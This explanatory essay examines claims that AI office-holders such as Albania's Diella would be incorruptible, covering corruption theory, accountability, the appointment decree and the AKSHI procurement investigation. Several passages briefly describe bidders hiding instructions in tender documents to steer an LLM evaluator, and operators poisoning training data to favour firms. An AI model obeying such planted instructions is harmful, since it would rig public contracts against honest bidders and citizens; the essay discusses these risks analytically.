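# The claim that AI office-holders are incorruptible, and their use to deflect blame

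## The claim, its history and the terms needed to judge it

An AI office-holder is an artificial intelligence system to which someone gives, or claims to give, a public office such as minister, mayor or board member. Politicians and campaigners in several countries have argued that such a system would serve more honestly than a person because nobody could bribe it and it would have no prejudices and never tire. The best-known version comes from Albania. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, a computer-generated woman in traditional Albanian dress, as minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. Rama said Diella would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption" (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2025). A tender is a competition in which firms bid for a public contract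 under published criteria.

Rama called Diella a "servant of public procurement" that would make tendering "100% incorruptible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). He also promised to "wipe out every potential influence" on bidding and make the process "totally accountable", according to the BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM*. Rama added that Diella has no cousins, so it cannot practise nepotism. The journalist Nicole Anliker summarised the sales pitch as a minister that never sleeps, draws no salary and has no personal interests.

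A week after the announcement, the avatar gave a three-minute speech on two large screens in parliament. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes it as saying, "I have no personal ambition or interests either". Rama's government had been considering an AI-run ministry for at least a month by then, according to the OECD's *Albania Proposes AI-Run Ministry to Combat Corruption* (2025), which recorded this in mid-August. The BBC noted that the appointment was legally symbolic.

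### The same pitch before Albania

A similar argument appears almost eighty years earlier in Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story "Evidence", published in 1946 and reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950). Its hero, Stephen Byerley, runs for mayor while a political opponent spreads the theory that he is a robot. After the election Susan Calvin, a psychologist who studies robots, tells him that a robot would make the best possible civil executive, "incapable of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". Her confidence rests on the Laws of Robotics, rules inside every robot in Asimov's fiction that prevent it from harming people. Rama instead trusts Diella because it lacks things such as a salary, relatives and ambitions.

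The first real attempts came late in 2017. That November the New Zealand entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen unveiled SAM (Semantic Analysis Machine), a chatbot he had developed with Victoria University of Wellington and the company Touchtech. Its replies for Newshub's *The robot running for NZ Prime Minister in 2020* (2017) included "Unlike a human politician, I consider everyone's position, without bias", next to a warning that some answers might be inaccurate or incomplete. Victoria University of Wellington's *Meet the world's first virtual politician* (2017) makes the same claim, and in it one of the lead researchers presents SAM as a response to dissatisfaction with politics. Gerritsen, however, acknowledged to Digital Trends that it would be incorrect to suggest that such bots entirely eliminate bias.

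A month later a petition asked for Alisa, the voice assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, to be on the ballot for the 2018 presidential election. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, names the organiser as Evgeny Rodionov, a YouTuber. In words close to those used later in Albania, his campaign site described Alisa as "not led by emotions" and as a candidate that "doesn't seek personal advantages", according to The Moscow Times' *Artificial Intelligence Robot 'Alisa' Nominated for Russian President*. The Next Web's *To hell with democrats and republicans* (2017) lists the site's six reasons to vote for the assistant, including that it was always available and did not tire or age.

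In April 2018 a human candidate, Michihito Matsuda, ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, using the image of a robot. In a street speech translated in SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts* (2018), he asked voters to let artificial intelligence determine policies from city data. On Twitter he promised "impartial and balanced politics", as grape Japan reported. CNN Türk's *Bu robot belediye başkanlığına aday* also attributes to him the statement that there would be no room for bribery, favouritism or sentiment, while the English-language accounts emphasise impartiality. Matsuda has since stood for office several times, and Patrick reports that he now promises to replace all politicians with AI.

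Voters supplied part of the argument themselves. In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* (2022), a speech on the ethics of AI, Karsten Wendland recounts that journalists who took up the Tama story asked voters in various countries why they would vote for an AI. People answered that it would be neutral, fairer and less prone to self-interest, corruption and patronage, and that it would need no pension. Wendland gives no numbers, so his account is evidence that the idea was circulating by then, but not of how many people held it.

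Romania's government was the first of these sponsors to hold power. On 1 March 2023 the prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced an honorary adviser named Ion. He explained that the name is the mirror image of *noi*, the Romanian word for "we", as reported in Stiripesurse's *PM Ciuca publicly introduces ION, the first honorary government advisor*. According to the OECD, the company Humans.ai and local researchers had built Ion to gather citizens' opinions from an online platform and from social media. Khatsenkova's *Romania's prime minister has hired the world's first AI government adviser* (2023) quotes a line from the launch, "My role is now to represent you, like a mirror". Ion was presented as a faithful listener, with no claim about honesty over money.

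Before 2025, sponsors of AI politicians mostly promised attention and impartiality, which answer the complaint that politicians do not listen. In Albania, the complaint was corruption. The Tirana Times recounted that by September 2025 several former ministers were in prison or on trial, prosecutors had charged the mayor of Tirana with corruption and money laundering, and public procurement was among the most scandal-prone parts of the state. Rama made incorruptibility, a minor point in earlier campaigns, his whole case for Diella. While SAM and Ion were supposed to find out what people wanted, Diella, as Kayser-Bril points out, was supposed to deal with contracts, where there is money to steal.

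### Bribery, favouritism and capture

Corruption is usually defined as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. The economist Robert Klitgaard defines it slightly more widely, as "the misuse of office for unofficial ends". His *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998) lists bribery, extortion, influence peddling, nepotism, fraud and embezzlement among the acts it covers. He advises anyone who wants to think clearly about corruption to begin by separating its types, and these distinctions matter a good deal for procurement.

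Bribery is an exchange. A firm pays an official, who then awards it a contract, overlooks a defect or moves its file to the top of the pile. Favouritism needs no payment. An official steers business to a cousin, a party colleague or a former employer out of loyalty or habit, and may not break any rule by doing so. *Automating anticorruption?* (Ceva and Jiménez, 2022) gives the example of an office-holder who appoints a friend as personal adviser. The appointment may be lawful, but something has still gone wrong if the office-holder then listens only to the friend and cuts off the rest of the cabinet.

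Capture of the rules happens earlier, when a private interest shapes the law, the policy or the criteria. Officials who later apply them correctly, taking no money and favouring nobody, still deliver the result that interest wanted. Klitgaard ranks corruption that distorts policies among the forms with the greatest economic cost, and contrasts it with corruption that decides who gets a particular contract. The distinction matters in Albania, where, according to the Tirana Times, opposition parties and independent experts speak of "state capture", an entanglement of organised crime with the political elite. Rama's remarks about bribes, intimidation and cousins concern bribery and favouritism, not capture of the rules.

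### Klitgaard's formula

Klitgaard's best-known contribution is a formula that appeared in his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption* and that he restated ten years later:

C = M + D − A

Klitgaard's formula is that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Monopoly is sole control over a good or service, as when only one office can issue a building permit. Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes the rules allow, such as who gets the permit, how quickly and on what conditions. Accountability is the likelihood that the official will have to answer for the choice. Klitgaard expects to find corruption wherever someone has a monopoly and discretion but answers to nobody, whether the organisation is public or private and whether it is in Ouagadougou or Washington. He calls corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion", and writes that many officials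 will give in when bribes are large, detection is unlikely and penalties are light.

The formula is loose as arithmetic. Its terms share no unit, and adding them implies that discretion increases corruption even where a dissatisfied citizen could go to another office. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"* objects to it, though it counts Klitgaard among the giants of the field. The formula works well enough for the "vulnerability assessments" for which Klitgaard recommends it, in which reformers search an institution for places where power is exclusive, open-ended and unwatched.

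In the formula, an AI office-holder is supposed to help by reducing D. Ceva and Jiménez set out the reasoning of those who favour automation: if software applies the same encoded rules to everyone, unscrupulous bureaucrats have less discretion to sell. A United Nations guide to anti-corruption policy from 2003 had already listed the regulation of officials' discretion as a key reform. But the other terms may change too. M could rise if a single system decides every tender in a country, and because A is subtracted, a fall in accountability increases corruption. Writing Δ for the change in each term, corruption falls only when ΔM + ΔD is smaller than ΔA. On this account, a large cut in discretion does no good if accountability falls by the same amount.

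Klitgaard's remedy was to repair systems by fostering competition, changing incentives and strengthening accountability. He recommended this on the assumption that "we cannot engineer incorruptible officials and citizens", whereas Rama proposes to engineer such an official.

### Accountability as a relation

*Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, distinguishes two common uses of the word "accountable". It can refer to a virtue, meaning that an official is open, fair and conscientious, or to a mechanism, meaning an arrangement under which somebody can call the official to account. A politician who promises that a procurement system will be "totally accountable" could mean either, but an outsider can check only for the mechanism.

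In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is an official or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Usually the actor first informs the forum of what it did and why. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, before it passes judgement.

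Bovens argues that an official who cannot face consequences is merely providing information, though he does not require that anyone impose them. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, a disciplinary measure or a prison sentence, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need not come from the forum. An ombudsman, an official who investigates citizens' complaints, often has no power to punish but can expose misconduct to a parliament that does.

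Neither transparency nor consultation meets this definition, though both can pass for accountability. A government may publish every bid and every score, and this helps, but publication alone does not oblige a particular person to answer to a particular forum. Consultation takes place before a decision, while accountability comes after. The definition also requires an actor, and with an AI office-holder it is unclear who that is. A system can produce text that reads like a justification, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for the system to face consequences. In Albania's case, a decree names a human, Rama, who "also holds responsibility for the creation and operation" of Diella's virtual ministry, according to Channels TV.

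### Language models and the people who run them

Recent AI office-holders are built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text in reply to text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. The parameters stay fixed when someone uses the finished model, and its information about the case at hand comes from the text it is given, such as standing instructions, documents and a question. It builds its reply piece by piece, usually with a little chance in how each piece is chosen, so the same question can get different answers. An LLM can also trigger actions in other software, such as searching a company register or filling in a form, if someone has connected it to that software and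 allowed it to act.

The operator is the person or body that configures, runs and can switch off an AI system. The configuration is the set of instructions, criteria, weights, data sources and permissions that the operator gives the system. For a procurement system, the operator writes the instruction to reject bids that lack a tax certificate, decides how many points a low price earns, chooses which databases the system may consult, and determines whether its output is advice to a civil servant or takes effect by itself. The operator can change any of these between tenders, and also chooses the system's name, face and costume. The operator and the developer of the underlying model are often different organisations. Anliker identifies the body behind Diella as AKSHI, the state information agency, which built it in collaboration with Microsoft and reports directly to the prime minister.

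### The stages of a tender

Suppose a health ministry is buying ambulances. First, someone decides that the country needs forty ambulances this year rather than a hospital wing. The specification then sets out what the ministry will accept, such as the engine, range and delivery date. It can be so narrow that only one manufacturer is able to meet it. Eligibility rules then limit which firms may compete, typically to those with a minimum turnover, past experience and a clean criminal record.

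In the evaluation, officials score the bids of the eligible firms, often by combining points for price with points for quality. A common method of scoring price divides the lowest price by the bid's own price and multiplies by 100, so the cheapest bid gets 100 points. If firm A asks €100,000 per vehicle and firm B asks €120,000, A gets 100 points for price and B about 83. If the evaluators then give A 60 points for quality and B 90, A wins by 88 to about 85 when price counts for 70% and quality for 30%, but B wins by about 87 to 80 when they count equally. Both sets of weights may be lawful, and the ministry has to publish its choice before the bids arrive.

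After the evaluation, the ministry awards the contract, and losing bidders can appeal to a review body or a court. Once the contract is running, the supplier may ask for more money, more time or permission to supply a cheaper model of stretcher, and an official may agree. A firm that expects officials to favour it at this stage can afford to bid low.

People make judgements at every stage of procurement. Ceva (2026), in *Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?*, stresses that it "is not a mechanical exercise", because officials have to interpret eligibility criteria and settle disagreements about trade-offs. Accounts of Diella's role differ. AFP reported that it would take all decisions on public tenders (*Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption*, Dawn, 2025). Anliker describes the task as comparing bids, which would cover little more than the evaluation stage.

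### The argument in premises

The claim that an AI office-holder is incorruptible can be written as a short argument:

1. Corruption comes from officials' private interests, weakness and prejudice.
2. An AI has none of these.
3. The AI makes the decision.
4. So the decision is clean.

Most of this is close to the surface of what Rama and the avatar said. The missing cousins and the missing salary belong to premise 2, and "all decisions on public tenders" is premise 3. To get from a clean decision to the recommendation that an AI should have the job, a further premise is necessary, which the sponsors leave unstated:

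5. Nothing valuable is lost when no person holds the office.

The argument is valid only if premise 1 means that corruption comes *only* from these human failings and premise 3 means that the AI *alone* decides. The promise of tenders "100% free of corruption" depends on both. Weaker premises are easier to defend, for example that corruption often comes from private interest and that software takes over part of the decision, but they support only the conclusion that tenders would be cleaner than before. Some supporters make only this weaker claim. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in corruption and the Western Balkans at King's College London, told the BBC that an AI tool could show more clearly whether a bidder meets the criteria "if it is programmed correctly". Ceva, who opposes AI ministers, accepts that AI can compare bids and flag suspicious patterns.

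Ceva objects to premise 1, that corruption comes from private failings. She and Maria Paola Ferretti define political corruption as the unaccountable use of the power of office to pursue an agenda that the office-holder could not justify by the mandate for that power. Ceva notes that, on this definition, an institution can act corruptly even when no one pockets money. Ceva and Jiménez add another objection to the premise. Systemic bribery and clientelism (trading favours for political support) involve many people, and some officials join the practice long after those who started it have left. Removing one weak or greedy person would leave the rest of the system in place. Capture of the rules raises a similar difficulty for the premise.

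Critics of premise 2, that an AI has no interests, weaknesses or prejudices, reply that it has counterparts of them. Instead of bribing an official with cash, a bidder might hide an instruction in its documents to steer the LLM that reads them. Ceva and Jiménez warn that human bias can enter through the design of an algorithm and persist through the whole automated process. Anliker reports that Rama called Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father". That description gave critics another argument, since an impartial judge of bids should not be loyal to one politician.

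The third premise, that the AI makes the decision, draws the most varied criticism. Operators write the configuration, and whoever controls it may control the result. Kayser-Bril argues that someone could alter Diella's code or poison its training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace, which would make collusion safer than it is among humans. The government has disclosed nothing about the training data or the decision-making algorithms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Albania Is Showing the Perils of Outsourcing Democracy to Algorithms*. Wendland points out that a real person with a political agenda was behind the AI in the Tama election. In the story that follows "Evidence" in Asimov's *I, Robot*, machines that manage the world economy begin to make small errors, and Byerley first suspects that people are feeding them false data, so that "the trouble is human". Human sign-off,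 the requirement that a person approve an AI's recommendation before it takes effect, also bears on premise 3, because the AI does not decide alone if the person's approval is a real choice.

Other critics do not contest the first three premises but dispute that the conclusion in 4 follows from them. An honest evaluation of bids is little evidence that a procurement was clean if only one firm can meet the specification, or if the contract doubles in price after signature. A decision free of corruption may also be wrong because the system misread a document or the criteria were foolish.

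The objections from political philosophy concentrate on premise 5, that nothing valuable is lost. A researcher and philosopher who spoke to Channels TV argued that once a machine takes public decisions "there is no longer accountability", and worried that a supposedly right answer would cut off deliberation. *The first AI government minister*, an Arab News commentary on the appointment, observes that people who place the most hope in technology tend to have the least confidence in human nature, and sees digital authoritarianism in the attempt to cure democracy with software. Ceva fears that officials will say "the computer decided". The system would then be an accountability shield, meaning that the people who made a decision could avoid answering for it by pointing to the system. Albanians saw this possibility at once. On the day of the announcement, one of them wrote on Facebook, "The stealing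 will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella", in a comment that the Tirana Times printed. Another objection to premise 5 is that such appointments, even purely ceremonial ones, accustom people to the idea of machines holding formal authority.

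## Albania's AI minister: promise, legal form and record

Diella was a chatbot for almost eight months before Rama called it a minister. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which manages Albania's digital public services, launched it on 19 January 2025 on the government's e-Albania portal. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, dates the portal to 2013 and describes procurement as a central pillar of the country's digital plans. According to Anliker, Diella's first version answered citizens' questions and guided them step by step through online procedures.

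AKSHI built Diella on OpenAI's models, which it accesses through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. The agency's staff wrote the scripts and workflows that steer the replies, so AKSHI is the operator and OpenAI is the developer of the underlying model. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, founded by the former British prime minister, presented "Diella 2.0" and a planned version 3.0 as part of its own work on digital government, the Tirana Times reported. Critics in Albania complained that the government was outsourcing a critical state function to a foreign private body.

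A few months after the launch, Diella was given the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha and animated as a woman in the costume of Zadrima, a region in northern Albania. By the middle of 2025, the assistant had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents and access nearly 1,000 services. Diella guided people to the documents through conversation, but e-Albania's existing software still generated them. This guidance is useful to someone who cannot find the right form, but it does not involve choosing between competing applicants, as a tender does.

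### The decree of 12 September 2025

Rama introduced the new minister at an assembly of his Socialist Party on 11 September 2025. bne IntelliNews described the minister's job as overseeing all public procurement, while GovInsider wrote that it would "eventually" handle all procurement decisions.

The next day President Bajram Begaj signed the decree that made Rama prime minister again. Its second article gave Rama "responsibility for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence", in the Associated Press translation carried by Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Some other translations use "ministry" instead of "minister".

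Published accounts disagree about the date of the decree and which article contains the clause. Kayser-Bril dates the decree to 19 September, and a Tirana Times report dated 11 September places the clause in Article 3. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* gives 12 September and Article 2. The president's office supports this version in a statement printed in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. The office said that the president had that day decreed only the prime minister, that the ministers would follow, and that Article 2 assigned the prime minister a specific function proposed by the Socialist Party. The Associated Press quoted the clause on 12 September, so the 19 September date cannot be right.

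On 15 September Begaj appointed sixteen ministers, and Diella was not among them. Euronews Albania explains the omission by citing Article 2, but Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* described the new decrees as creating a virtual ministry led by an AI. The sixteen included a human minister of state for public administration and anti-corruption, Adea Pirdeni. The government's website nonetheless presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

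### The constitutional objection

According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, because a minister answers to citizens and an algorithm cannot. He added that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not define who is legally accountable for what an AI does.

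When journalists asked Begaj on 12 September whether the appointment violated the constitution, he stopped short of describing Diella's role as a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). His caution fits the wording of the decree. Diella would break the rule about natural persons if it sat in the Council of Ministers, but under Article 2 it does not sit there, and Rama only takes on an additional task.

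The opposition objected to the decree. A month later, DW reported legal opinions against the idea of an AI minister, but no court ruling. It concluded that the decree gave Rama control over "an entity that has no legal existence". The label has confused even specialists such as U4, which introduces Diella as the world's first AI member of parliament.

Rama presented Diella as a minister free of human ties, but the decree recognises only Rama as an office-holder, and he has a party and allies and must win elections. This does make accountability easier. The decree identifies an actor, in Bovens's terms, so parliament, the courts and the press know whom to question about the system.

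### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

Parliament met on 18 September to debate the government's programme and vote on the cabinet. The opposition, which disputed the result of the May election, was already hostile. Rama interrupted his presentation to give Diella the floor, and the screens in the chamber showed a video of the avatar. The speech, as quoted by DW, included the lines "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function" and "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". The lawyers disputed the claim that Diella was constitutional.

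Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Eighty-two Socialist members voted for the government while the opposition took no part. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's members of parliament, called Diella "a propaganda fantasy".

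The session had a political effect, as the scheduled debate on a new government collapsed. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had used AI "to create a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy and programme. Whether Rama intended this is a matter of opinion. The session is not evidence of what the system can do, since playing a video requires no procurement software.

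### What the minister did next

On 26 October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant AI assistants for members of parliament. Jakes reported in the New York Times article *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* that the avatar also spoke at international conferences. In February 2026 Diella won a government innovation prize at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, which had received more than 1,500 submissions from over 100 countries.

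Much less has been reported about Diella's actual work. In October 2025 DW found that it was still greeting e-Albania users with simple answers, and found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role. The government had given no details of how people supervised it. "Right now, Diella is just a chatbot, not an autonomous system," said Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist. Four months later Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, still described it as a chatbot, and Semanaj again said there was no public evidence that it had become anything more. In August 2026 IntelliNews reported Rama's promise that Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had said that the system's decisions would be auditable, but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

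AKSHI may have tested Diella internally without disclosing it, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that Diella played no part in any tender. But to show that it improved procurement, someone would have to name the tenders it took part in and compare them with similar ones it did not, for instance by the number of bidders, the price paid or the share of appeals that succeeded. Without such a comparison, it remains unproven that Diella has made tenders cleaner, as the government intended.

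On 5 December 2025 the Pravda network, a group of sites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, falsely reported that police had arrested Diella for taking a bribe in cryptocurrency. The Tirana Times traced the story to a satirical article that the network had presented as news.

Diella's face also led to a lawsuit. Bisha says the contract she signed in December 2024 allowed the use of her image and voice for one year, and only for the e-Albania chatbot. She learned of the ministerial role when she watched Rama's presentation at home. According to Shehu, Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped produce the avatar. She wants €1 million in damages and asked the administrative court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, sees the case as more about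 personal data than copyright, because Albanian law treats a face and a voice as personal data and forbids their use beyond the agreed purpose. The government says the claim has no basis.

### The investigation into AKSHI

On 16 December 2025, eleven days after the false report about Diella's arrest, Albanian prosecutors carried out an operation against an alleged criminal network at the top of AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. The Special Anti-Corruption Structure (SPAK), Albania's prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, worked with the National Bureau of Investigation on the operation. Tirana Times (2025) reported security measures against eight people. AKSHI's director general and deputy director were placed under house arrest. According to Shehu, the special court for corruption and organised crime had ordered the measures.

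The details of the scheme given below are prosecutors' allegations. They accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of creating a structured criminal group to manipulate AKSHI's tenders, including through violence and hostage-taking, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*. *AKSHI public procurement scandal*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the number of rigged procedures at twelve or more and describes the beneficiaries as a network of companies the two men owned. Prosecutors suspect the agency's two leaders of belonging to the group.

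The fullest account comes from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), whose findings IntelliNews summarised in August 2026. According to the prosecutors, senior AKSHI officials steered tenders towards the group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

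An investigation published in the Tirana Times reported that companies that won AKSHI's contracts tended to have very high net profit margins, and that one firm belonging to Beqiri had revenue of nearly €18 million. High margins would be expected if the winners had faced little real competition, but they do not prove that anyone rigged a tender, since software can also be profitable for honest reasons.

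If the kidnapping took place as prosecutors suspect, it shows important limits to the original promise. Appeals by losing bidders are one of the main ways rigged awards come to light. A system that compares bids, even without bias, cannot detect that a losing bidder dropped his appeal because someone threatened his life, since the file would show only that he withdrew.

By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director and her deputy with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and had also charged two owners of technology companies. These charges set out what prosecutors suspect while they investigate. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the four, a step that would send the case towards trial. OCCRP found that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

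Agasi and Beqiri both escaped arrest in December 2025. Police had arrested Agasi by late August 2026, when Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) wrote that his arrest had drawn new attention to allegations beyond procurement. In September, on the anniversary of Diella's appointment, AKSHI was still under investigation for the alleged rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

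The case concerns Diella's operator, AKSHI, which also runs the e-Albania platform and several state databases. It is not evidence that anyone bribed, altered or misused Diella itself. If the allegations are true, people who sold public contracts were in charge of the agency that would have configured a system meant to stop such sales, and corrupt insiders can benefit from a system that outsiders cannot audit. Even if the courts acquit everyone, the case shows that it matters in practice who operates an AI minister. Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that allegations against the institution inevitably affect the credibility of the system it manages.

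The scandal also raises doubts about oversight of AKSHI. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) reported that no oversight or security body other than the special prosecutors appeared to have detected or publicly addressed the alleged group, and that the case implicated high-ranking police officers. The governing majority welcomed the prosecutors' work but, according to the newspaper, avoided the subject of political responsibility, although the decree had made the prime minister personally responsible for the agency's AI minister.

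### The plan of 17 November 2026

Rama returned to the subject at the presentation of a new procurement model on 17 November 2026. Under the model, a central purchasing body plans and carries out procurement for ministries, with advice from UNOPS, the United Nations agency for project services and procurement. A new electronic system is to support it. According to the government's text of the speech, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready "today" to begin building that system. The software through which Diella is to supervise tenders did not yet exist fourteen months after the appointment.

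The speech is more specific about the job than anything Rama said in September 2025. In the administrative part of the job, Diella would use more than 40 public registers to assemble a virtual file on each business, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates from different offices before they bid. This resembles what the chatbot already does for citizens, and it could bring real savings, especially for small firms without staff for the paperwork.

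The more ambitious part covers four tasks that Rama placed under Diella's oversight:

- drafting the technical specifications
- calculating the price limit, the most that the authority is prepared to pay
- examining the bids
- evaluating them

The first two tasks come before any firm has bid, so the plan covers earlier stages than the comparison of bids that Anliker described. At these stages, someone can fix the result in advance by tailoring the specification or setting a price limit that leaves room for a kickback. Rama did not explain what oversight would involve. Diella might draft the text, flag suspicious passages in officials' drafts, or be able to block a tender, and each role would give it a very different amount of power.

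According to the government's summary, technology will support every stage of the process, while humans will still make the decisions. Rama repeated this in remarks quoted by Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*. He also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which would appear soon and handle a number of procurement processes. He promised that losing bidders would be able to check a tender's records by hand, sheet by sheet, so that the process would not be closed inside Diella's screen. In the same passage, he looked forward to a time when Diella and Gjoni would have much more control over the process.

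This is a considerable retreat from the promise of September 2025, when AFP reported that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders. It is sensible because a losing bidder who can inspect the records can use them in an appeal. But it removes the ground for calling the minister incorruptible, because the official who makes the final decision may have the relatives, debts and party membership that Diella lacks. The plan would also concentrate purchasing in one body and one system. Under Klitgaard's formula, that is an increase in monopoly, which specialised staff and better records would have to outweigh.

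### The figures in the speech

Rama supported the plan with statistics about Albanian procurement:

| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures negotiated directly, without a competition | 2.4% in 2025 | 31% in Albania in 2012 |
| Contracts that attracted a single bid | 23% in 2025 | 32.3% in the EU in 2025 |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the EU |
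| Score for public procurement from SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the EU | 81 out of 100 | Highest average in the region |

None of these numbers measures Diella's work. The fall in direct negotiation took thirteen years, and Diella existed only in the last year, mostly as a guide to online forms. The single-bid figures are also from 2025. Rama cited the numbers to argue that reform had started long before and that the new system would continue it, and he did not credit Diella with them.

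These figures are also limited as measures of honesty. A low share of single-bid contracts suggests that firms think it worth competing, but if two companies from the same network both bid, the contract still counts as competitive. The share of directly negotiated procedures is based on their number, not their value, so a €190 million contract counts the same as a €50,000 one. Rama conceded that the EU's economy has a different structure, which weakens the comparison of small firms.

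The Llogara Tunnel, one of Albania's largest infrastructure projects, cost €190 million. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) records that on 31 October 2025 SPAK announced an indictment against Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, alleging that she had manipulated procurement procedures for the tunnel. Even if a court found the allegation true, a single case like this would barely change the figures in a table of percentages.

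Rama responded to the attention such cases receive by comparing procurement to surgery, where one failed operation makes the news while 60,000 successful ones each year do not. Scandals are indeed a poor guide to how often things go wrong. But a harmed patient usually shows symptoms, whereas a well-rigged tender produces a complete file, a lawful-looking winner and often a finished road. Nobody can count the unreported cases as successes without investigating them.

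The European Commission, which assesses Albania's progress towards EU membership every year, has been less reassuring than Rama's table. When Diella became a minister, the Tirana Times noted that the Commission was among the international bodies that had repeatedly named corruption in procurement as a major obstacle to membership. On 4 November 2026, less than two weeks before Rama's speech, the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, presented the Commission's latest progress reports. Genc Pollo, the president of Paneuropa Albania, titled his Tirana Times commentary on them "No Good News From Brussels", which is a critic's verdict, not the Commission's wording. The Commission's long-standing complaint and a high score from SIGMA can both be justified, because a country can align its procurement law with EU directives, as Rama says Albania has almost finished doing, while officials and firms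 continue to arrange who wins contracts.

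## Whether an AI official can be bribed or manipulated

Klitgaard called corruption a crime of calculation, and economists write the calculation as a condition. An official accepts a bribe when

B > p × F + m

B is the bribe, p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty, and m is the moral cost, the smallest sum that would overcome the official's own reluctance. Suppose a firm offers an official €50,000. The official has a 5% chance of getting caught, would lose €400,000 in fines, salary and pension if caught, and has a moral cost of €20,000. The right-hand side comes to €40,000, so the official takes the money. If auditors double the chance of detection to 10%, it rises to €60,000 and the official refuses.

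### What a bribe can offer a language model

The sponsors of AI office-holders are right that an LLM cannot be bribed in the ordinary sense. It has no bank account and no use for money, and a payment would not change its parameters. It also has no relatives to favour, although it may prefer some bids for reasons that nobody intended. If a bidder writes an offer of money into its documents, the LLM receives the offer as text. That text could still influence the reply, but it would work as persuasion, whether or not the bidder ever paid.

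People capable of the kidnapping that prosecutors suspect in the AKSHI case could also frighten an evaluation committee. They could not frighten an LLM, but they could threaten the people who run it.

One small incident shows how little influence money can have on an AI system. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office. A customer offered Claude $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. According to Anthropic, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. This was a mistake, since Claude's job was to run the shop at a profit, but a greedy person would have taken the offer.

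But an LLM is as indifferent to prison and fines as it is to bribes, so investigators cannot deter it by raising p, and lawmakers cannot deter it by raising F. The remaining term is m, the moral cost. The closest thing an LLM has to a moral cost is its tendency to refuse improper requests, which comes from its training and instructions. If a bidder's words can overcome that tendency, no other term in the formula will deter the LLM. The bidder also risks very little by submitting a slanted document to an LLM, whereas offering cash to a human official could lead to a call to the police.

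### Persuasion and forged papers

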